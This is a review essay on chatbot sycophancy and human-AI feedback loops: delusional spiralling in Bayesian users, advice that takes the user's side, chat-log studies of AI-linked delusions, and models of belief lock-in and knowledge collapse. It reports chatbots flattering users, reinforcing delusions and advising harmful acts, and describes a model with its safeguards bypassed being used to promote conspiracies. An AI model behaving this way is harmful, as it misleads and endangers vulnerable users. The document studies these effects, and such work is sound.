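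GPT-4o disagreed only because it was instructed to, so its shift shows how easily a conversation can weaken such an instruction. The users mostly kept their opinions, but GPT-4o stopped opposing them. Few people outside the laboratory tell a chatbot to oppose them, so many conversations start closer to agreement than these did.

### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models what could happen when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user. The researchers use "delusional spiralling" to mean that a user becomes dangerously confident in an outlandish belief over long conversations. One of their examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe,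 and he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

The researchers, two of whose three institutions are departments of MIT, wanted to know whether this requires faulty reasoning. They therefore gave their simulated user perfect reasoning. The user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out undecided. In the simulation, the safe claim is true. Each round has four steps:

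1. The user voices one of the two views. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts at random. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks either at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the view she has just voiced.
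4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. At each level they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users ever became at least 99% sure of the false claim. They tested chatbots that could invent facts and chatbots that reported only true ones. They also compared users who assumed the chatbot was impartial with users who knew it might be sycophantic but not how much.

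| | User assumes impartiality | User knows about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent facts | Spiralling increases with sycophancy, up to half of users | Much rarer, but above the impartial baseline at 10–50% sycophancy |
| Chatbot reports only true facts | Rarer, but above the baseline from 10% sycophancy | Rarer than for unsuspecting users, but above the baseline from 20% sycophancy |

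A small calculation shows how true facts can mislead. Suppose the undecided user hears about a real case of a severe allergic reaction to a vaccine. A fact like this has a 60% chance of turning up if vaccines are dangerous and a 40% chance if they are safe. By Bayes' rule, her new probability that they are dangerous is

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

A second misleading fact takes her to 69% and a third to 77%. She passes 99% once she has heard 12 more misleading facts than helpful ones. This is unlikely if the facts arrive at random, because helpful ones are more common. A truthful but always agreeable chatbot changes which facts she hears:

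| View she voices | Chance of a misleading fact, impartial chatbot | Chance of a misleading fact, agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are dangerous | 40% | 64% |
| Vaccines are safe | 40% | 16% |

The 64% is the chance that at least one of the two facts is misleading (1 − 0.6²), and the 16% is the chance that both are (0.4²). While she is undecided, her chance of hearing a misleading fact averages 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But the more she believes the false claim, the more often she voices it, and the more misleading facts she gets. Above about 71% confidence, most of the facts she hears are misleading, so the conversation tends to push her further from the truth. If it lasts long enough, at these odds she has roughly a 15% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the false claim, compared with less than 1% with an impartial chatbot. Most users still come to believe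 the truth, and they do so faster with the agreeable chatbot.

Her mistake is to treat selected facts as a random sample. If she knew how the chatbot chose them, the first misleading fact would move her only to about 57%, and she would give extra weight to any fact that contradicted what she had just said. In the simulation, informed users still have to infer how sycophantic the chatbot is. This is easy if it agrees almost every time, harder if it agrees only occasionally, and harder still if everything it reports is true. Torres also came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy, but he continued to spiral.

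The model shows that rational users can spiral, but not how common spiralling is. Its simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctors to consult and never ends the conversation early. It is also uncertain how much sycophancy the model should assume. Chandra and colleagues cite a sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% in leading models, from SycEval, a benchmark of mathematical and medical questions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, models gave up a correct answer to match a user's wrong belief 14.66% of the time. The higher figure therefore probably includes less harmful kinds of agreement.

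### Advice that takes the user's side

In ordinary conversations, an AI's agreement can influence how people treat each other. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. That figure seems to be in percentage points, because the human rate was zero in one of the three sets of questions. That set had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The rates exclude replies that took no clear side, which were common for general requests for advice.

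The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got sycophantic answers with those who got critical ones.

| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
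|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

For real conflicts, willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In their messages to the other person, half of the participants in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters in the other group. Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a human made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

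The experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. The main results also describe what people intended to do after one exchange, and nobody followed up to see who apologised.

People rated the answers that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more inclined to return to the same source with similar questions. Since developers use both ratings and usage statistics, this preference could make later models more agreeable, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Returning users also supply more of the next round's ratings. To use invented figures, if half the conversations in one round were flattering and half were candid, and people came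 back after 60% of the flattering ones and 50% of the candid ones, flattered users would make up about 55% of those who returned.

This preference may also appear outside the laboratory. *When AI Colludes* describes a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Those with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than average. Training on thumbs-up would therefore reinforce some distortion, though the study doesn't show that most users reward it, because few conversations get a rating and those that do aren't typical.

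### Delusions linked to chatbots

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Conversations tended to go on much longer after declarations of romantic interest or friendship.

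Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used chat logs from 19 people, most of them from the same support group, to estimate how users and chatbots influenced each other. They used a language model to identify messages that endorsed a delusion, which made up 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots'. They then estimated how much each of these messages raised the chance of another, and for how long.

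| Influence | Initial strength | Messages until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

(Strength is on a logarithmic scale of odds. The last column counts messages by whichever side is being influenced.)

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it became the larger effect after about two messages. Averaged over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest, which is consistent with its earlier replies staying in the context. A delusional idea could therefore persist in the chat after the user had stopped pressing it.

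A statistical model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs better than one without it. But with some 390,000 messages, even a weak relationship would improve the fit, and something else, such as a sleepless week, could make both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies stranger. Mehta and colleagues say the method can't prove causation and that an experiment would be unethical. The results also may not hold for newer models, because at least ten of the 19 people mainly used GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in simulated conversations and pushed back more.

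Psychiatrists disagree about whether such cases amount to a new condition, often called "AI psychosis". Au Yeung and colleagues set out both sides. One argument for a new condition is that the cases look different from established psychotic disorders. People report fixed beliefs, often that the chatbot is conscious or loves them, but rarely hallucinations or disordered speech. Many patients with psychosis feel that an outside force controls them against their will, whereas some of these users willingly let the chatbot make their decisions. People have long had delusions about radios and televisions, but a chatbot can reply to a delusion and help develop it. A recognised diagnosis could also prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use, give researchers a common definition and help regulators count cases.

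On the other side, doctors can already record chatbot use as one of the stresses behind an episode, and existing diagnoses such as acute and transient psychotic disorder may cover many of the cases. The name "AI psychosis" also implies a cause that nobody has established. Journalists and doctors mostly hear about dramatic cases, and nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as heavily without harm. The label could add to stigma or distract from other problems, such as a chatbot that endlessly reassures someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It could also create its own feedback loop if people learn about the condition online or from a chatbot and reinterpret their experiences to fit it.

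The evidence is still too thin to support a separate diagnosis. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show how many of them would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot. Augustin and colleagues found no reported case that establishes causation. In one published case, the patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication. In November 2026, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues were still calling for long-term studies in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. Doctors don't need to wait for those results to ask patients about chatbot use, which both Au Yeung and colleagues and Augustin and colleagues recommend.

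### Conversations that correct false beliefs

A chatbot can also talk people out of a false belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conspiracy beliefs fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is unusually large for persuasion research. *Just the Facts* (2026) investigated why and found that the effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, when they instructed it to inform instead of persuade, and when they halved the length of its replies. Belief fell most when the AI argued from facts, and there was no comparable link with rapport, storytelling or empathy.

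A single message tailored to the person's belief also worked, so correction doesn't seem to need repeated exchanges, whereas a spiral in Chandra and colleagues' model does. In both cases the AI picks facts based on what the user says, but when correcting a belief it picks facts that count against it.

AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. It changed people's beliefs in both directions, though shifts of at least 40 points were more common when it argued against the theory (16% of participants, compared with 7%). The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and another copy of the model rebutted the false claims, which more than reversed the increase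 in belief.

These results may not apply to delusions. The participants had beliefs that evidence could still change, while psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to evidence. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. A chatbot that offers counter-evidence may therefore help most while a belief is still forming.

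## When does a loop turn small errors into firm beliefs?

Chandra and colleagues' simulated user was misled because the chatbot chose facts to suit her. When many people share a chatbot, false certainty can also arise without this selection. It's enough for people to treat their own opinions, passed back by the chatbot, as independent confirmation. Qiu and colleagues call the result lock-in, a state in which a dominant belief no longer yields to contrary evidence. They hypothesize that the loop between people and language models will eventually lock in false beliefs. They support this with a theorem and a simulation, and also looked for early signs of lock-in in chat records.

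### How the lock-in model works

Suppose 100 commuters and a chatbot are estimating how long a bus ride takes. The true answer is 30 minutes. Every day each commuter times one ride, with a typical error of one minute. The chatbot, modeled like any other participant, also gets one measurement a day. Each participant keeps two estimates. The private estimate is the average of their own measurements. The combined estimate also includes what they have heard from others, and it is the only one they share.

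Qiu and colleagues measure certainty as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate. If each measurement has a one-minute error, it adds 1 to the precision, so precision is a count of rides. Someone who has timed ten rides has a private precision of 10.

Each day the chatbot learns the commuters' combined estimates, and the commuters learn the chatbot's. To merge two estimates, a participant adds up the precisions and takes an average weighted by them, as Bayes' rule requires for independent evidence. They may first discount what they hear. A trust value of 0.2 means treating a stated precision of 100 as if it were 20. If *c* is the chatbot's stated precision, *u* is each user's, and *N* counts all participants including the chatbot, then

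cₜ₊₁ = (t + 1) + (N − 1)λ₁uₜ

uₜ₊₁ = (t + 1) + λ₂cₜ

Here λ₁ is the chatbot's trust in each user, which represents the strength of preference learning, and λ₂ is each user's trust in the chatbot. The first term in each line is the participant's own evidence.

The general version puts all the trust values into a matrix **W**, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is how much participant *i* trusts participant *j*. The two equations then become one:

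**q**ₜ₊₁ = **p**ₜ₊₁ + **Wq**ₜ

where **p** lists everyone's private precision and **q** lists everyone's stated precision. In the bus example, the chatbot's row has λ₁ for every user, each user's row has λ₂ for the chatbot, and all other entries are zero because the users don't talk to each other.

Double counting can turn small errors into firm beliefs. Suppose one commuter times a ride at 31 minutes and shares her estimate. The chatbot's next estimate includes her 31 minutes, but she treats it as new evidence and counts her ride again. The other 99 commuters count it too, and the chatbot then learns it again from all of them.

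The chatbot's stated precision is multiplied by λ₂ when a user adopts it, and by (N − 1)λ₁ when the chatbot collects it from all the users. Each round trip therefore multiplies certainty by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and lock-in occurs when this loop gain exceeds 1. Certainty then grows exponentially, while real evidence grows by the same amount each day. In the general version, lock-in occurs when the spectral radius of **W** exceeds 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which each repeated multiplication by **W** eventually stretches a list of numbers.

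The theorem as printed mistakenly describes the private estimate as failing to reach the truth above the threshold. A private estimate is the average of someone's own measurements, so it approaches the truth whatever the chatbot does. The theorem must be about the combined estimate, because the proof in Appendix B defines the error on that estimate. At exactly 1, the combined estimate still approaches the truth, but with too much confidence.

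### A worked example

With 100 users and both trust values at 0.2, the gain is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. With both at 0.05, it is 0.25. If everyone starts with no evidence, the chatbot's stated precision develops as follows:

| Day | Rides timed by everyone so far | Stated precision, trust 0.2 | Stated precision, trust 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 202 | 22 | 7 |
| 5 | 505 | 273 | 28 |
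| 6 | 606 | 714 | 36 |
| 8 | 808 | 3,004 | 52 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 12,206 | 68 |

At the higher trust level, the chatbot's certainty exceeds what the real evidence supports on day 6 and is 12 times too high by day 10. By then, each commuter has timed ten rides but states a precision of 1,019, which is more than all the existing evidence supports. When she merges her own average with the chatbot's estimate, her average gets 1% of the weight. By day 20 it gets 0.002%, so one more ride hardly changes her combined estimate. Her earlier rides still have some influence because they also reach her through the chatbot.

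The excess certainty matters more because the estimate doesn't keep improving. Rides from the first days have gone round the loop most often, so they dominate the estimate. On day 10, the chatbot's estimate is about as accurate as the average of 192 separate rides, and it never becomes more accurate than the average of about 194, however long the commuters continue. At the lower trust level, the chatbot understates its certainty, but its estimate is as accurate as the average of 242 rides on day 10 and 530 on day 20, and it keeps improving.

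A "false belief" here may be only slightly wrong, because the theorem proves only that the locked-in estimate has no chance of being exactly right. In this example, the estimate would typically be off by four or five seconds on a 30-minute ride. The loop makes that error permanent and also hides it, because by day 20 the chatbot's stated precision implies an error of less than a fiftieth of a second.

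A small permanent error becomes a large one if the early evidence is misleading. Suppose roadworks add ten minutes to every ride on the first two days. At the higher trust level, those two days make up three quarters of the chatbot's estimate, so it stays about 7.5 minutes too high however many normal rides follow. At the lower level, the error falls to 2.3 minutes by day 10 and 1.1 by day 20, close to what an average of all rides would give. Early reports about a new disease or a breaking news story could mislead in the same way.

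### How realistic are the assumptions?

Qiu and colleagues describe their threshold as a relatively weak condition. With 100 users, trust only has to exceed 0.1 in both directions, and with a million users, 0.001. Trust can also differ between users and change slowly over time, as long as the products of the two trust values, added up over all users, stay above a number greater than 1. Twenty credulous users with trust of 0.3 in both directions would be enough (20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8), even if the other 80 nearly ignored the chatbot. The sceptics would lock in too, because exponential growth eventually outweighs any fixed discount.

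The condition is easy to meet only if the chatbot's trust in each user does not fall as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member less in larger groups, and that a poll of millions may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot's trust falls in proportion to group size, so that λ₁ is 1 divided by the number of users, the group size cancels out and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Users would then have to treat the chatbot's opinion as more precise than its stated precision. Whether a billion users make lock-in almost certain or no more likely than a hundred users do depends on how training turns many similar opinions into confidence, and there appear to be no measurements of that.

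The model also assumes that nobody knows about the loop. Users treat the chatbot as an independent source, and the chatbot treats users' opinions as if it had never influenced them. If participants could trace each piece of evidence to its origin, they would count it only once, and the loop would not amplify it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) sets up a test of whether AI models can do this. In each of three rounds, a simulation adds an AI-derived report to the prompt and has one to three simulated people repeat it. Every report links to the one it came from, and none contains new evidence. The test measures how far the AI's confidence drifts over the three rounds, and then whether it responds correctly to a new observation. A perfect reasoner would ignore the repetition and respond only to the observation.

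Real people are probably somewhere in between. Many know that chatbots learn from what people write, but few could say how much of a chatbot's answer about bus times came from their own neighbours.

The third assumption is that nobody checks the answer from outside. Qiu and colleagues leave open how fact-checking, or abilities an AI acquires without human data, would interact with the loop. In their model, an outside check would have much less effect if it came late. Suppose the bus company publishes an official figure that carries as much evidence as 1,000 rides, and the commuters trust it fully. The figure would make up 97% of a commuter's new estimate if it came out on day 5, but only 0.1% if it came out on day 20.

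People don't generally behave like the commuters on day 20. In the conspiracy theory experiments, a single conversation changed the minds of people who had believed in one for years. Human certainty seems to level off, and people can decide that an old source was wrong and discard it, which the model doesn't allow. On the other hand, the model leaves out conversations between users. Including them would add positive numbers to the trust matrix, which can raise its spectral radius but never lower it.

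### A simulation with language models

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to see whether the same thing happens with opinions in ordinary language. Each simulated person held a belief of under ten words on a question from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The four questions included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after a cancer diagnosis.

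Another copy of the model played an authority on the subject. In each round, the authority read beliefs from the group and gave its own view. The researchers told each agent that the authority had expertise, specified how much to trust it, and asked for an updated belief. GPT-4.1 then rated every belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

On all four questions, the agents ended up close together near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, they started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and were tightly bunched around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The pattern held across eight runs. In one exchange, an agent believed that Ginsburg had lost her legacy because of her pride. The authority told it that her decision showed resilience and dedication, and the agent at once concluded that her resilience justified staying, though the researchers had given it only "slightly elevated" trust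 in the authority.

The instructions probably explain part of this. The agents were told not to call the question complex and to take an unambiguous stance, which rules out the middle of the scale. The authority was told to choose a belief from those already in the group. According to the paper, the authority sees every agent's belief, but the published transcripts list only five at a time. A group that copies from small samples can converge by chance alone. All 100 agents were also copies of one small model, so they shared whatever leanings it has.

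A larger gap is that the agents never received new evidence. Lock-in requires a belief to survive contrary evidence, so the agents' agreement alone doesn't demonstrate it. The simulation also couldn't show convergence on a falsehood, because questions such as Ginsburg's legacy have no agreed answer. Qiu and colleagues say they want future simulations to include empirical evidence. The simulation supports the claim that a shared authority can make a group agree, but the claim about firm false beliefs rests on the theorem.

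### When the AI averages what people believe

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different rule of learning, in which certainty can't grow without limit. Each person receives only one piece of information, at the start, and then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. Economists call this DeGroot learning. The weights add up to 1, so beliefs stay within the range of the original information, and under mild conditions everyone reaches the same consensus. The consensus can still be skewed, because well-connected people's information counts for more than it should.

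The AI joins in as follows:

new AI output = ρ × old AI output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs

new belief = (1 − β) × weighted average of other people's beliefs + β × AI output

A low ρ means the AI updates quickly, and β is how much a person relies on the AI. The training weights in the first line determine whose beliefs the AI learns from most.

Imagine a town where two thirds of people live north of a river and one third live south. Any two people on the same side are five times as likely to be in contact as two people on opposite sides. Everyone's information is equally good, so the north's should have 67% of the influence on the consensus. Without AI it has 76%, because northerners mostly hear each other and southerners hear a good deal from the north. Now add an AI whose training weights match the population exactly. The paper's formula gives these figures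 for the north's share of influence:

| How much people rely on the AI | Fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | Slow AI (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on both sides | 72% | 69% |
| 2% in the north, 80% in the south | 80% | 73% |

The slow AI improves on 76% in both cases. The fast one helps in the first case and does harm in the second, with the same training weights. In the second case, southerners mostly adopt the AI's output, which draws mainly on the north. By the time the AI next draws on southerners' beliefs, those beliefs contain its own output and have lost most of the information southerners started with. A slow AI keeps its first output longer, and that output was formed before the AI had influenced anybody.

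Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove a general version. They ask which training weights would improve the consensus for every pattern of reliance and across a wide range of segregation. Practically no weights do if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, though some do if it updates more slowly. For the proof to apply in a town like this one, the range must extend from more than 4 times as many contacts within groups as between them to more than 40 times.

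Giving more weight to a neglected group doesn't reliably help. When both groups rely on the AI equally and only a little, extra weight on the minority overcorrects if the groups mix freely, helps if they are moderately segregated, and does harm again if they are highly segregated. Weighting the majority too heavily is worse. In this town, an AI that took more than 80% of its training from the north would always worsen the consensus, and the harm would grow with segregation.

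The case for slow updating depends on the model's assumption that no information arrives after the start. Under that assumption, an AI loses nothing by relying on its first snapshot. If the facts changed, a slow AI would keep spreading outdated ones, and the model can't capture that harm.

### Local and global aggregators

The same paper compares one global AI with several local ones, such as a model trained on a particular community. Suppose northerners know about the town's hospital and southerners know about its harbour. The truth about each is 1, and people who know nothing about a subject start with a belief of 0. In the table, 100% means the consensus reaches the truth. The figures assume moderate updating (ρ = 0.5) and 20% reliance on the global AI. Each side relies 20% on the local AI for its own subject and 10% on the other.

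| | Hospital (north knows) | Harbour (south knows) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 24% |
| One global AI | 72% | 28% |
| Two local AIs | 86% | 51% |

With the global AI, the two figures always add up to 100% because the same weights apply to both subjects, so any gain for the south on the harbour means an equal loss for the north on the hospital. The local AIs avoid this trade-off because each learns only from people who know its subject. The paper proves that local aggregators give better results than no aggregator on every subject, and that replacing them with one global aggregator makes results worse on at least one subject.

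Part of this advantage is built into the assumptions. Uninformed people start with a belief of 0 and pass it on as if it were knowledge, whereas real people might say they don't know. The global AI must also use the same training weights for every subject. A language model could learn to answer questions about the harbour mainly from text by people who work there, which would make it behave more like a set of local aggregators. The result still shows that listening to the right people on each subject matters more than listening to everyone.

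### When good advice reduces effort

In both of these models, people keep contributing what they know. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens if AI advice is so good that people put less effort into learning. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug to get a system working also gains an insight that might help others if it ends up on a public forum. If an AI fixes the bug, the insight may never appear.

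The model divides knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge, such as how diseases work, is shared by a community. Context-specific knowledge is about one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. A person's effort produces both, but only the second repays that person directly. AI supplies context-specific advice and, in the basic version, no general knowledge. Each generation chooses its effort *e*, and the stock of general knowledge *X*, measured as precision, changes according to

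1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λIeₜ) + Σ²

Here λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and Σ² is how much the world changes between generations, which makes old knowledge less useful.

Effort is more worthwhile for people with more general knowledge, because someone who understands diseases learns more from examining a patient. It becomes less worthwhile as AI gets more accurate, because the advice already covers the case. Better AI therefore lowers effort, which shrinks the shared stock of general knowledge, and this lowers the next generation's effort further.

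Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The threshold is 4. At that elasticity, a 10% cut in the reward for learning reduces effort by about a third. To see where the 4 comes from, suppose the stock is already small and falls to a hundredth of its size:

- The reward for effort falls to a tenth, because for small stocks it is proportional to the square root of *X*.
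- The effort needed to maintain the stock falls to a ten-thousandth, because the loss per generation is proportional to *X*².
- With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls to a hundredth, far more than maintenance needs, so the stock recovers.
- With an elasticity of 6, actual effort falls to a millionth, so the stock shrinks towards zero.

Above 4, a community can therefore settle at either a high level of general knowledge or none, depending on where it starts. As AI becomes more accurate, the community has to start with more knowledge to reach the high level. Beyond a certain accuracy, the high level disappears and the community ends up with no general knowledge wherever it started. Below 4, the community doesn't get stuck at zero, but its shared stock of general knowledge still shrinks as AI improves, approaching zero as accuracy grows without limit.

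In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, people's welfare rises with AI accuracy at first and later falls, so they consider a regulator who deliberately makes the AI's advice less accurate. If the stock of knowledge has fallen too low, the best policy in the model is to withhold the advice until the stock recovers, and then to cap the advice's accuracy. The cap would leave little room for error. When effort is elastic enough for a trap to exist and the community is very large, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy that makes collapse unavoidable. Pooling human knowledge more effectively, by contrast, always raises welfare in the basic model.

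### Objections to knowledge collapse

In the model, each generation consists of identical people who live for one period and learn only for their own benefit. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts, whose main activity is often teaching and correcting others, for reasons such as reputation or the welfare of their dependents. AI advice doesn't remove those reasons. Robbins borrows the idea from research on human evolution, in which grandmothers help explain why people live long past childbearing age.

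The objection is mathematically sound, because a steady contribution that doesn't depend on learners' effort means the stock can't stay at zero. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove this for a different source, data that AI systems generate and check without human help. If the stock can never exceed 1, an inflow of only 0.01 per generation holds it at about 0.095 when everyone else has stopped learning. That is still a loss of more than 90%, and the inflow may not last. Today's experts were once beginners who had to work things out, and if beginners leave that to AI, there will be fewer experts to teach the generation after them.

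Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, focus on the elasticity, which the whole result depends on but the original paper doesn't estimate. It probably also varies between fields, since doctors must complete years of training however good AI becomes. They add that people may put the effort they save into harder problems that also produce shared knowledge. If this happened widely, the mechanism would fail.

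The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public forum for programming questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported in 2024 that the number of questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That fits the model, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats or company wikis. Knowledge that moved there would still exist, but outsiders would find it harder to use.

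Two other assumptions are open to doubt. The first is that AI adds no general knowledge. AI already produces new knowledge in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, so the basic version doesn't describe those fields. The second is that advice about a specific case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. This may be true of a doctor who has to interpret a recommendation, but a patient can take the right pill without knowing how it works. This assumption becomes weaker as AI completes more tasks from start to finish. People would still know less, but their decisions wouldn't necessarily get worse.

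### Overconfidence, skew and lost effort

The three models locate the damage in different places:

| | Lock-in | AI aggregation | Knowledge collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Certainty outgrows the evidence | Some people's information counts too much | People learn less, so shared knowledge shrinks |
| New evidence | Keeps arriving but hardly counts | None after the start | Arrives only if people make an effort |
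| What tips the balance | Trust in both directions and, if trust doesn't shrink to match, the number of users | How fast the AI updates | How accurate the advice is and how elastic effort is |
| Does the AI learn from people? | Yes | Yes | No, its accuracy is fixed |

The last row matters for the loop because AI advice in the knowledge-collapse model stays equally good while human knowledge disappears. The spiral therefore runs from one generation's effort to the next, and AI only reinforces it. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and colleagues, 2026) includes a decline in the AI as well. In its model, people can do a task themselves, use AI or do nothing, and the AI gets worse as later versions train on its own output. The effect on welfare depends on how severe this decline is and how strong people's incentive would be to do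 the task without AI.

The effect of slower updating also differs between the models. It protects the consensus in the aggregation model, but in the lock-in model it would only delay the outcome, because each pass through the loop would still multiply certainty by the same factor.

The failures can combine. In the lock-in model, commuters keep timing their rides forever, however sure they are of the answer. If a confident chatbot leads them to stop, as the knowledge-collapse model would predict, their estimate can stay wrong even when trust is well below the threshold. For example, if they stop after two days of roadworks, they won't have the later times they need to find out that the bus is normally faster.

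## Does the whole loop show up in chat records?

The lock-in theorem shows what a strong loop would do, but not whether the real loop is strong. So Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public set of chat records from a free website. They analysed 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users from April 2023 to April 2024. This is the main attempt so far to detect the full loop, from a model to its users' ideas and on to the next model.

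WildChat doesn't show what people believe or what OpenAI trained on. Qiu and colleagues instead measured conceptual diversity, which is how widely the ideas in users' messages are spread across subjects. If the loop favours ideas that are already common, messages should become more alike long before any belief is locked in. They tested two hypotheses:

1. The ideas in people's messages become less diverse over time.
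2. The trend turns downwards when a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one.

A steady decline would suggest only that talking to a model narrows what people write about, which could happen even if the model never changed. A decline that speeds up when the website switches versions is meant to show that people also influence models. If a new version has learned from people whose ideas the old version had already narrowed, it should narrow those ideas further.

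### Why a bend could point to a cause

Qiu and colleagues looked for such turns with a regression kink design, a method economists use to study, for example, whether higher unemployment benefits keep people out of work longer. In many countries the benefit rises with past earnings up to a cap. If a graph of time out of work against past earnings is smooth except for a bend exactly at the cap, the benefit is the likely reason, because little else about people changes abruptly at that income.

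In the WildChat test, the date replaces earnings and the version change replaces the cap. The method fits one curve to the diversity scores before the change and another to the scores after it, then tests whether their slopes differ at the date of the change. If the score was rising by 0.001 a week before the change and fell by 0.002 a week afterwards, the bend would be −0.003 a week. Slow influences, such as the public getting used to chatbots, should affect both sides about equally and leave no bend.

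This design has an advantage over comparing people who chose different models, because the website changed versions behind the scenes and users didn't decide which side of the date they were on. But a date is a weaker dividing line than an income cap, because anything else that changed that month could also explain a difference between before and after. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their results early-stage evidence.

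The website offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and each changed version twice during the year. One of the GPT-4 changes could not be tested because the site had suspended GPT-4 from July to October 2023. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, gives budget reasons for the suspension. The three remaining changes were the switches to the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and to the January 2024 version of GPT-4.

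### Lineage diversity

Qiu and colleagues first had a language model list the concepts that each conversation mentioned or implied. In their example, someone asks about "reality shifting", the supposed ability to move one's mind into another reality, and whether any government has studied it. The list for the user includes "reality shifting", "government" and related ideas such as "conspiracy theory" and "spirituality". Across WildChat, the model listed about 5.4 million concepts.

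A clustering program then arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips, broader groups above them and a single root that covers everything. "Baptism" and "communion" might meet in a small branch about Christian rites, while "baptism" and "income tax" might meet only at the root. Lineage diversity measures how large a branch it takes, on average, to hold two concepts picked at random from people's messages:

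D = 1 − log(average of N/n) ÷ log N

Here N is the number of concepts in the whole tree and n is the number in the smallest branch that contains both concepts of a pair. A score of 1 means all pairs are unrelated, and 0 means everyone mentions the same concept.

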